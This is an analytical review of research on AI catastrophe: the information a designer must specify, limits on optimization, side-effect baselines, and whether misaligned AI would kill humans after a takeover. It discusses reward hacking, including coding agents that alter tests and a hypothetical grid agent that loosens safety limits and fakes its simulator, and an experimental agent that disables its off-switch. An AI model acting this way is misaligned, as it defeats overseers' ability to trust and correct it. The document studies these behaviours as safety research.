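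### Why random behaviour can be safer than competence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund and colleagues, March 2026) argues for the much stronger conclusion that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe under virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes, unless its designer has supplied an enormous amount of information about human preferences.

In the model, the environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. The designer's true reward for an outcome lies between −1 and 1. The agent, which has only a proxy for that reward, learns exactly how the environment works and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

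The model's two reference values are forerunners of baseline and orthogonal value. Contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best expected true reward available to a policy that contains no information about the environment or human preferences. An untrained neural network would typically supply such a policy. Primordial value, $\overline{V}$, is the best expected true reward that an agent can achieve if it knows the environment perfectly but maximizes a reward function that contains no information about the environment or human preferences, such as the output of an untrained network.

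Contemporary value can be far higher than primordial value. Suppose a control room has 10,000 buttons, of which 9,001 leave the world as it is and the other 999 each cause a different disaster. Only one of the 1,000 possible outcomes is good. Someone who presses a button at random leaves the world unharmed about 90% of the time. An agent that knows what every button does, and ranks the outcomes in an order unrelated to human preferences, leaves it unharmed only 0.1% of the time.

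Random actions rarely cause harm because most actions lead to the same outcome, which is why an untrained robot just falls over. An agent that knows what its actions do can choose among outcomes, and it has no reason to favour one just because many actions lead to it. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal may therefore rearrange the world.

It also means that the safety of random behaviour depends on the environment. In their later paper on the definition of catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that random actions could in principle make some environments radically worse. If 9,001 of the buttons caused disasters, pressing buttons blindly would be almost as dangerous as pursuing an arbitrary goal.

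### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$. The threshold lies between $q = \overline{V} + \overline{\sigma}/2$ and $V_0$, where $\overline{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the true reward that an agent earns by maximizing the best unrelated reward function. Their main theorem gives the least information that the proxy reward $\hat{r}$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$ for the agent to reach this threshold:

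$$I(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\max_o p_{\mathrm{att}}(o)}\left(V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right).$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the two rewards, in bits. If a designer describes their preferences in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least that many bits long. On the right, $p_{\mathrm{att}}(o)$ is the attainability of outcome $o$, the probability that a capable agent would succeed if it tried to bring about $o$, averaged over the environments it might face.

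Suppose the threshold is 0.9, $q$ is about one in a million ($2^{-20}$), and no outcome has an attainability above one in a million. The expression in brackets is then about 17.5 bits, and dividing it by one in a million gives 17.5 million bits, or about two megabytes.

To see where the large number comes from, imagine sorting all outcomes at random into a million boxes. Only one box will turn out to be attainable, depending on circumstances the designer cannot foresee when writing the objective. The agent will take whichever outcome in that box has the highest proxy reward. For the proxy to be safe most of the time, the outcome it ranks highest must therefore be safe in most of the million boxes, and the designer has to supply some information for each of those boxes.

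The rarity of good outcomes has a modest effect on the bound because $q$ appears inside a logarithm. If $q$ were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the bound would only double. Making every outcome a million times less attainable, however, would multiply the bound by a million.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real figures to be far larger. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole future sequence of requests, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that an adequate plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative and were not estimated from data.

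### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Under this assumption, knowing that people like one future would not help predict whether they would like another that differs only in the colour of a door. Marklund and colleagues recognize that real preferences are much more regular, and they prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that it uses the attainability of groups instead of single outcomes. They expect the bound to remain large because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable.

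That is plausible if the groups are small. But if one group contained every future with humans in it, and a capable agent could nearly always bring about one of those futures, dividing by the attainability would make almost no difference. With the other figures unchanged, the theorem would then require only about 18 bits, just over two characters of text. How much a designer has to specify therefore depends heavily on how far human preferences generalize, which the theorem assumes.

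Another condition is that the range of outcomes the agent can attain carries no information about what people want. If this holds and rewards are independent, primordial value equals the average true reward of an outcome. An agent with an unrelated goal then produces outcomes that are, on average, no better than ones drawn without regard to human preferences. The relabelling derivation gave the same result, also from a symmetry assumption.

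The actual world may violate this condition. People have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so pleasant futures may be easier to reach from here than from a random state. In the toy world, humans are alive in 25% of the reachable states but in only 0.1% of all states. If reachable futures are unusually good for people, even an agent with an unrelated goal will produce better results for them than the average over all outcomes. Marklund and colleagues dropped their earlier definition of catastrophe because of this kind of dependence, writing that its validity "relies on nonobvious facts about the environment".

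In the model, the designer must also fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, so nothing the agent later discovers about people can improve its goal. The model therefore describes an agent that understands what people want but has no reason to care, rather than one that revises its objective as it learns about them. Marklund and colleagues call this continual learning of preferences a promising remedy. The designer could correct the agent as it works, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

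### Limiting the agent's capability

If the required information is out of reach, the designer can limit the agent instead. In the March 2026 model, Marklund and colleagues do this by penalizing policies for straying from an uninformed starting distribution $P_0$. The agent chooses a distribution over policies that maximizes

$$\lambda \cdot (\text{expected proxy reward}) - d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0),$$

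where $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the chosen distribution $P$ is from $P_0$, and $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. At zero pressure, the agent behaves as if it were untrained. As the pressure grows, it comes closer and closer to maximizing the proxy. In the solution, each policy's probability is proportional to its probability under $P_0$ multiplied by $e^{\lambda \hat{v}}$, where $\hat{v}$ is the policy's expected proxy reward.

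Suppose there are 1,000 policies that are equally likely at the start. Half are good, with a true value of 0.8 and a proxy value of 1. Another 499 are mediocre, with a true value of 0.6 and a proxy value of 0. The last one is a disaster with a true value of 0, but a flaw in the proxy gives it a proxy value of 2.

| Optimization pressure $\lambda$ | Expected true value | Chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
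| 0 | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 98% |

Moderate pressure improves the result because the proxy is right about most policies, but an agent under strong pressure ruins it by concentrating on the one policy where the proxy is most wrong. Marklund and colleagues call the general result Goldilocks' Law. Some proxy and some level of pressure will bring the expected value above $V_0$, however little information the designer can convey, as long as the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

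In the example, though, the pressure that gives the best average in the table also makes the disaster 13 times as likely as at the start. Expected value can rise along with the risk of catastrophe, so anyone worried about extinction would have to check that risk separately. The designer also can't use the theorem to find the right level of pressure. Developers already use rough versions of the idea when they penalize a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour during later training, or stop training early.

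### Goals that do not conflict with human survival

An AI whose only goal is to keep one warehouse at 18 degrees could achieve that goal equally well in many states of the world with people and many without. If it takes the easiest route, it will probably adjust the heating and leave everything else alone.

The March 2026 model rules this out by the way it breaks ties. When several outcome distributions have the same expected proxy reward, the agent takes whichever comes first on a fixed list of outcome distributions, however much it would change the world. If an agent that values all outcomes equally instead took the first policy on a list of policies, it would act without using anything it knew about the environment, just like an uninformed agent. When all uninformed policies are equally good, it would achieve contemporary value. But this agent also counts as maximizing an unrelated reward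 function, so primordial value would be at least as high as contemporary value, and the gap that the theorem depends on would disappear.

An AI that values everything equally is a special case. Soares's forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) is about an AI that does not care about people but can always pursue its goals better with more resources. The warehouse AI might become such an AI if it kept looking for ways to make the right temperature slightly more likely.

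Soares argues that such an AI would have several reasons to kill people. It could use the energy in living things to do its work faster. Even if there is far more energy elsewhere, it could harvest both, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than collecting it takes. The AI might also enclose the sun to capture its energy, which would freeze the earth. People who have built one superintelligence could also build another, and killing them might be easier than watching them well enough to prevent it.

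Some people still keep horses because they like them, even though cars have replaced horses for most work. Soares accepts that an AI might spare humans for a similar reason, but thinks that giving it even a little of the right kind of concern is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

### The price of leaving people alone

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied under the post that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping the earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, which would lose it only a tiny fraction of the resources it could eventually have. For a very powerful AI, guarding against human interference would use a similarly small share of its resources.

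An AI spares people when $w > c$, where $c$ is the share of its total achievable value that it would give up by sparing them and $w$ is the share it would gain from their being alive. With Christiano's figure for resources, a preference worth more than a billionth of everything the AI cares about would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people readily spend more than that on preserving nature or treating fictional characters well. Christiano therefore thought that whether an AI had any slight preference about humanity mattered much more than how many resources it could gain by killing people.

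The AI could also have a slight preference against human survival. If we knew nothing about the AI and considered a small liking for human survival as likely as an equally strong aversion, the chance of survival would be close to 50% once $c$ was negligible. This estimate is far above the toy world's 0.1% because it compares only sparing people with killing them, not every possible arrangement of the world.

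Soares challenged that comparison in a reply, arguing that an AI might well care about something resembling humans and then build an optimized replacement instead of keeping the originals. Soares compared this to people who want to preserve nature but might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and so would change nature deeply. Because many replacements are possible, a vague preference for human-like things protects existing people much less than a preference for leaving them alone.

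Another commenter thought that an AI trained on human culture might come to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, without wanting to create humans if there were none. This preference depends on the starting point, so an AI that had it would treat two identical final states differently if people had been killed on the way to one of them. A ranking of final states alone cannot express that difference. The comment offers no evidence that training produces this preference, but it shows how the present existence of people could influence an AI's goals as well as its opportunities.

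Small delays also matter more when AIs are fighting over resources. A few days hardly affect what a civilization can eventually achieve, but they could lose one side a war. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover. A weaker AI might also kill many people while seizing control because leaving them able to resist would be too risky. Soares expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would keep any fight between AIs short. That would remove the main cause of extinction Christiano foresaw, but Soares still expected the winner to use everything it could reach.

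Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. Another participant first gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, then lowered it to about 20%. Both called their views uncertain, and neither used a model to produce their estimates. Still, the estimates show that someone can expect a misaligned AI to take control of the world and doubt that it would leave no humans alive.

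Soares and Christiano partly agree. Soares conceded that the post had not shown that an AI would lack all concern for people, only what would follow if it did. Christiano accepted that a completely indifferent AI might kill people for their resources but thought other causes more likely. They disagree mainly about whether an AI is likely to be completely indifferent and whether a slight preference would protect people as they are.

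### What reward hacking shows so far

AI systems often score well on an objective in ways their designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, so it put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top, so it turned the red brick on its end and let it fall.

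A related problem is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. When keys were plentiful, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring chests. Another agent, trained in a densely wooded environment, learned to cut trees as fast as it could and caused deforestation in new environments.

For more recent cases, Marklund and colleagues cite a 2026 study of how readily capable language models exploit test cases, and reports of coding agents that changed the tests to improve their benchmark scores. In their hypothetical example, a similar agent runs an energy grid and is told to reduce outages. It relaxes the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a blackout. They describe most known reward hacking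 as benign and say that designers can usually correct the objective afterwards.

In June 2026, Thorstad argued that no known case of goal misgeneralization came close to the scale needed for AI to disempower humanity, and that many involved very simple systems. Thorstad also doubted that advanced systems would follow a badly worded instruction as literally as older ones did. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, the language model GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

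This is good evidence that a language model can understand what an instruction is for, but weaker evidence of what it would do under strong pressure to score well. A coding agent may be able to explain why it should not alter a test and then alter it anyway. Thorstad is right, however, that a small error in a goal need not grow into a catastrophic one. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that gives little reason to think it would try to remove everyone who preferred coffee.

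The March 2026 model also predicts mild results from agents with limited capability, so harmless past cases are weak evidence against it. An agent in a small game cannot take the world off its default course, whatever its goal. A better test would hold a flawed objective fixed and measure how the damage changes as the agent becomes more capable. Cross and colleagues cite experiments of roughly this kind, in which Gao and co-workers measured the losses from optimizing language models too strongly for an imperfect reward. Those losses were in the quality of the models' answers, which is very different from effects on human survival.

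Correcting an objective after a failure also works only if the failure leaves people able to correct it. Marklund and colleagues argue that designers can usually rule out any one failure once they know about it but cannot list all possible failures in advance. So far, nearly every known case has left plenty of time for repairs. Whether this continues depends partly on how much control people give systems before finding their faults.

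It is also unclear how well present systems fit the models. Developers often train an AI with rewards, stop before it has fully maximized them, and deploy it without further learning. Once deployed, it is not explicitly maximizing its training reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a system might still behave as if it were pursuing a fixed objective, and under what conditions it would be safe.

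## What counts as the default

Whether an AI takes the world off its default course depends on what that course is. In the toy world, the default was a stipulated 99% chance that people survive. For a real system, someone has to decide what "without the AI" means, and several answers are reasonable. Researchers who try to stop AI agents from causing side effects worked through this choice in detail because they had to write their answer into a program. A side effect is an unnecessary change an agent makes while doing its task, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room.

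Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaced the agent's ordinary reward $r$ with

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty should be large enough to make the agent walk around a vase, but not so large that the agent refuses to break eggs for an omelette. The paper, revised in 2019, treats the choice of baseline and the choice of deviation measure as separate questions. Later work on side effects takes its distinctions from this paper, although two of the paper's three baselines came from other researchers.

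### Three baselines and the incentives they create

The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began its task. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the latest step and then done nothing.

The starting state works well as a baseline if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that others make, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. In their example, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt, and a hungry customer eats it at the end. The agent's only task is to reach a certain square, which takes equally long whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that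 contains the sushi, so the penalty goes up. To avoid this, the agent knocks the dish off the belt, and the customer gets no meal.

The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer would also have eaten if the agent had done nothing. But it can lead the agent to undo its own good results, which is called offsetting. Suppose a vase on the belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses one point for each step on which the world differs from the baseline. If it rescues the vase immediately and leaves it in safety, it loses about 20 points and keeps 30. If it puts the vase back after collecting the reward, the vase breaks as it would have anyway, so the penalties stop. The agent might then lose only five points and keep 45.

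The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent only once for each action, so undoing the action later doesn't reduce the penalty. However, this baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, a broken vase is the default outcome. Researchers therefore forecast what would follow if the agent took the action and if it didn't, assuming it does nothing from then on, and compare the two forecasts.

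This helps, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe a case where it fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

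Closing the door is also offsetting, and it is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest going back to the inaction baseline and rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that an agent would lose reward by putting the rescued vase back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that some tasks have no clear moment of completion. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing also has a reason to avoid being switched off. Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

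### Relative reachability

Many earlier methods asked only whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. This treats all irreversible acts alike, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead ask how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It is 1 if the agent is already there and shrinks with the number of steps needed, or, in an undiscounted version, is simply the probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

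$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

Two vases, each whole or broken, have four possible states, all reachable while both vases are whole. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so the undiscounted deviation is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the states, and the deviation is 3/4.

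The factor $1/|S|$ gives every state the same weight, so this measure of departure from a default contains the uniform measure and is just as sensitive to how we divide up the states. Suppose the second vase, while whole, holds one of ten flowers, so that there are now 22 states. The measure is still 11/22, or 0.5, for breaking the first vase, but it is 20/22, or 0.91, for breaking the second. Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting the states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning those weights from human feedback.

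### Results in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents by trial and error in several grid worlds, for 10,000 episodes each. They combined each baseline with three deviation measures: an older test of whether the baseline state is still reachable, relative reachability, and attainable utility, which averages changes in how well the agent could pursue various goals. They ran every combination with 20 random seeds. They rated the agents' behaviour from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the best, using a score the agents never saw.

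Besides the sushi and vase worlds, they used one in which a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. These are the results for relative reachability in its discounted form:

| World | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | takes the dish away | leaves it alone | leaves it alone |
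| Vase on the belt | rescues it | rescues it, then puts it back | rescues it |
| Box | keeps it movable | keeps it movable | keeps it movable |

Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Adding a penalty with an unsuitable baseline lowered the score to 0, so the penalty caused the bad behaviour. In the box world, an agent with no penalty scored 0. An agent with the older measure also scored 0 under every baseline, because both routes make the starting position unreachable.

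In another test, the agent could disable a switch to avoid being turned off. With relative reachability and the inaction baseline, it disabled the switch. A version that penalized gains in reachability as well as losses mostly prevented this, presumably because staying on gives an agent more options than the baseline does. But penalizing gains also discourages improvements.

The experiments show that these incentives are real, at least in tiny worlds, but not that the method would work in large ones. The program had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the researchers chose $\beta$ by looking at the hidden score.

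Their 2020 paper replaced the penalty with a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode. It stopped once the researchers excluded tasks that would have become impossible anyway. A more scalable version, which estimated the reward with a small neural network, interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

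### When doing nothing is harmful

Suppose an agent is driving a car along a winding road. If at any moment it does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stepwise baseline would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. Following the road would be a better default, but that default is hard to define without referring to the particular task.

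Lindner and colleagues add that going back to the start doesn't always help, for example if the agent took over from a human driver on a motorway when the car was already moving. They suggest experts could design a safe default policy for such tasks, but this takes time and isn't always possible.

Part of the problem is that "doing nothing" has two meanings. It can mean that the agent sits idle at the wheel, or that nobody installed the agent, in which case a person would be driving. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein used the second meaning in 2017, and baseline value uses it too.

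The two meanings of the default, switching an agent off now and never having deployed it, diverge as people come to depend on the agent. When an AI first takes over an energy grid, the former operators can still step back in. Ten years later they have retired, and switching the AI off might black out the country. Almost anything the AI does then looks beneficial compared with switching it off, whereas a comparison with never having deployed it counts the lost human expertise as one of its effects. A government deciding what to do in the tenth year still needs to compare its options with switching the AI off, but it cannot use that comparison to judge whether deployment was a good idea.

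### One course or a range of courses

Even with a perfect forecast, the default could be either a set of probabilities or a particular course of events. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent stands idle in a room, and a person who walks in has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the person from knocking it over, nor break it when the person would have left it intact. But if the default is only a 10% chance of a broken vase, the agent could match that default by protecting the vase from the person and then breaking it itself one time in ten. The researchers would prefer to compare the outcome with what would have happened on the same occasion had the agent done nothing, but they are unsure how to do this outside a simulation.

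Lindner and colleagues see promise in comparing probabilities, because these average out accidental changes. Many real environments are chaotic, so even a small movement eventually changes the weather, and the world soon looks very different from any single course it might have taken. A penalty for such differences would discourage the agent from doing anything.

Baseline value is also an average over possible outcomes. If an AI removes a 1% risk that a pandemic kills everyone but creates an equally large new risk, it scores the same as the default, even though it would be responsible for any deaths it caused. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead looks at individuals, and counts a person as harmed if an action that is better on average leaves them worse off than the alternative would have.

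### How recent work uses the distinctions

Work since 2025 mostly keeps the idea of a default but specifies it for a particular decision. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI's expected harm as the utility that a default decision would have gained instead. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risks of AI agents, proposes fixing the default action in a contract so that the operator can't see the price and then switch to whichever default makes the agent look safest.

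*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that is adjusted during operation, which gives a formal guarantee about how often violations occur. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on unwanted changes by language-model agents has mostly tested finished systems rather than trained agents to avoid such changes.

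The word "baseline" serves two purposes in this literature. Marklund and colleagues note that work on side effects uses a baseline to measure an agent's impact and restrain its behaviour, whereas they use one to judge how well the agent performs. They also mention a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy in which the baseline is an agent that hands every decision to a human. This would solve the problem of the car, provided a competent human is available.

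### A default that contains other AI systems

Marklund and colleagues assume that people will keep improving the world if nobody deploys the agent. Those people will also keep building and using AI, so the default course includes AI even without that agent.

Suppose two companies in the toy world have each built an AI that would certainly kill everyone if deployed. If neither company deploys its AI, people survive with probability 0.99. Each company believes that the other will deploy with probability 0.9, whatever it does. The chance of survival without the first company's AI is then 0.1 × 0.99, or about 10%. Deploying it lowers the chance of survival by only about 10 percentage points, and the second company can make the same calculation. Neither calculation measures the 99-point drop caused by the two systems together. Reaching a lifeless state takes 0.15 bits of optimization when the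 other company's likely deployment is part of the default, instead of 6.6 bits when neither company deploys by default.

The degree of the catastrophe barely changes, because the gap between baseline and orthogonal value has shrunk along with the loss. But if each company is certain that the other will deploy, the default is extinction. Then neither AI makes anything worse, and the degree is no longer meaningful.

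The calculation is correct for a company that can control only its own decision, but a regulator that could stop both companies should use a default with neither AI. The baseline has to match the decision being judged. Otherwise any developer could excuse a dangerous system by pointing to a competitor, just as an operator could choose a flattering default if no contract set one. Similarly, a company that runs a thousand copies of an AI can't show that they are harmless by removing one copy and finding that little changes.

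Other AI systems can also make the default worse. If systems with poorly chosen goals already steer much of what people would otherwise steer, the baseline value is lower and each additional system has less to destroy. The measured harm of the last system deployed could then be small even if the systems together were disastrous.

### A default that ends badly

Humans might also die out without any AI. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated how high the risk from natural causes could be. If the annual extinction rate is a constant $\mu$, the chance of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. With a risk of 1 in 87,000, the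 chance would be one in ten, which makes that figure a lower but less certain upper limit. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, reduces this second limit to 1 in 870,000.

Over a century, these limits correspond to risks of about 0.7%, 0.11% and 0.011%. They might be too low, because nobody would be here to estimate the risk if our ancestors had died out early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found that correcting for it would usually raise the limits by less than a factor of two. The correction could be much larger if scientific observers almost never appear quickly, which they consider implausible. The limits are consistent with the fossil record of other mammals and the frequency of large asteroid impacts.

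The limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or declined. They exclude nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, human-made climate change and AI, which are probably more important than the risks they cover. Modern conditions can also make natural risks worse, since travel spreads diseases and a government could mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times the highest natural limit.

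Killing everyone would be difficult. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans, across the wide range of environments they live in, despite their efforts to respond. There is fairly good evidence that natural hazards won't end the default course within a century, but there is no comparable track record for the risks people create.

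The time of the comparison also matters. Suppose people would die out in 10,000 years anyway, and an AI kills them tomorrow. If we compare only the states of the world 20,000 years from now, the AI seems to have changed nothing important. Baseline value avoids this mistake because it adds up rewards along the whole course, although the discount factor determines how much the later centuries count.

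A bad default is a more serious problem for penalties on change. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) state that their default represents what would happen anyway, not a safe course of action, and that bad outcomes the agent did not cause are not its side effects. By this definition, an agent that sees an asteroid approaching and does nothing has caused no side effects.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tested a small version of this problem, based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a vat to save a child from drowning in it. In one of their grid worlds, the vat stood in the agent's way. An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal smashed the vat to clear its path, which rescued the trapped person in 98.7% of episodes. With a penalty for side effects, the agent left the vat whole and rescued the person in only 0.3%, because the penalty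 gave the person no more weight than the vat. Adding a reward for the other person's estimated well-being raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

### Improvements and the reversal test

Great improvements are also large departures from the default. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that, while doing another job, discovers how to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. A penalty on impact would discourage it from using the discovery. They also describe a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen.

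People can also be wrong to prefer leaving things alone. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. About 60% of those with the reliable supply wanted to keep it at its existing price, and fewer than 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with the less reliable service, 58% wanted to keep it and fewer than 6% wanted the more reliable one.

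Their test for this bias applies to anything that can increase or decrease, such as human intelligence, their main example. If people think that an increase would be bad and that a decrease would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning resembles the volume argument. Only a few values of a quantity can be local optima, so the actual value is unlikely to be one of them unless something put it there. Evolution, for example, has probably brought the ratio of heart size to body size close to its best value. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of explanation, and also accept that the costs or risks of a change can justify leaving things as they are. They argue that none of these reasons holds for intelligence.

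Their second version of the test separates the present state from the default course more clearly. A poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, so everyone receives a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and people will become more intelligent if nobody does anything. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd. Yet if the higher intelligence is welcome here, it is hard to see why reaching the same level by enhancement would be bad in a world that was never poisoned. Adding poison to keep intelligence where it is would be the kind of interference that the starting-state baseline encouraged in the sushi restaurant. The inaction baseline would let intelligence rise in this case, but a penalty on distance from that baseline would still discourage the enhancement in the unpoisoned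 world.

A penalty that treats all deviation as bad fails the reversal test by design. An AI that adds ten years to the average life and one that takes ten years away might receive the same penalty. Relative reachability is less biased, since it penalizes only lost options, but it still penalizes many welcome changes. For instance, if only the first of two equally good vases stays intact by default, and only the second stays intact when the agent acts, the deviation is 1/4 although nobody has lost anything.

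A value-based baseline avoids this error because an outcome can be better than the default. It also cannot change which option is best, since it subtracts the same number from each option's expected value.

Status quo bias can still enter through the values. If designers asked the electricity customers what they wanted, each group would favour what it already had, and the two answers would be nearly opposite. An algorithm that infers preferences from the present state of the world could likewise treat things people have merely failed to change as things they want. Deployment rules can also be biased. A rule that forbids every AI with a 1% chance of doing worse than the default does not account for what people lose by not deploying it.

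There can be good reasons for such a rule, since extinction is irreversible. Bostrom and Ord would count this as an argument from risk, which supports the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the test's demand in a way that Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought.

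Bostrom and Ord say that their reversal test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes. If a quantity is not at its optimum, a small step in one direction or the other will usually improve it, but a large step can pass the optimum and end somewhere much worse. The volume argument is about large changes to many quantities at once, chosen without regard to people. Even if the present world is far from the best possible, that is no reason to expect such changes to improve it.

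## Whether the argument proves too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning also leads to conclusions known to be false. Suppose a bridge player picks up thirteen cards and calculates that the chance of getting exactly that hand was about 1 in 635 billion. If this showed that the dealer had cheated, every deal would show cheating, because every hand is equally unlikely. The arithmetic is correct, so the mistake must be in inferring cheating from a small probability.

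Objections of this kind show that an argument has a fault, but usually not which premise to give up. They work only if the harmless case satisfies every premise, so a defender can reply by finding a premise it fails to satisfy.

### Five test cases

In its shortest form, the volume argument is that states containing humans are rare, so a process will end in some other state. Defenders normally say more, but the short form shows how much rarity alone can establish.

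Suppose somebody leaves a rock in a garden for a year. People are still alive at the end of the year in only a tiny share of all possible states, so the short form of the argument implies that they will be dead. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives being a rock as an example of something that would not bring about disaster. Similarly, Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent choosing random actions in Minecraft would leave the world only slightly worse than if nobody had deployed it.

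Natural selection is a more interesting case because it does reach rare states. In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, the mathematician Häggström considers all DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, about three billion base pairs. He puts the chance that a random one would produce a complex creature somewhere between 1 in 10^1,000 and 1 in 10^1,000,000,000, or about 3,300 to 3.3 billion bits. The short form of the argument implies that such creatures should not exist.

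The argument also implies that the engineers who design a Toyota Corolla will fail. As *Optimization* points out, cutting and nailing boards at random would not produce even a simple wagon. States in which a large retailer has a record year are even rarer than states with people in them, since the retailer also needs customers, shops and money.

The last case is a superintelligence that succeeds in serving humans. Suppose it brings about the best of the toy world's 1,024 states with people. Only one state in 1,048,576 is that good, so it has exerted 20 bits of optimization power. The AI that killed everyone exerted 16 bits, because any of 16 lifeless states would have met its goal. The best outcome is therefore a smaller target than the disastrous one, and nobody could tell which AI is dangerous from the sizes of the targets.

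### Corporations and governments

The corporation is a harder example to dismiss than the rock, because a large company pursues goals, can do far more than any one person and does not exist to serve humanity as a whole. Grace uses it to challenge a broader argument for AI risk, which includes the claim that most goals would be deadly. According to that argument, superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, the outcomes they seek will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and they could take control of the future.

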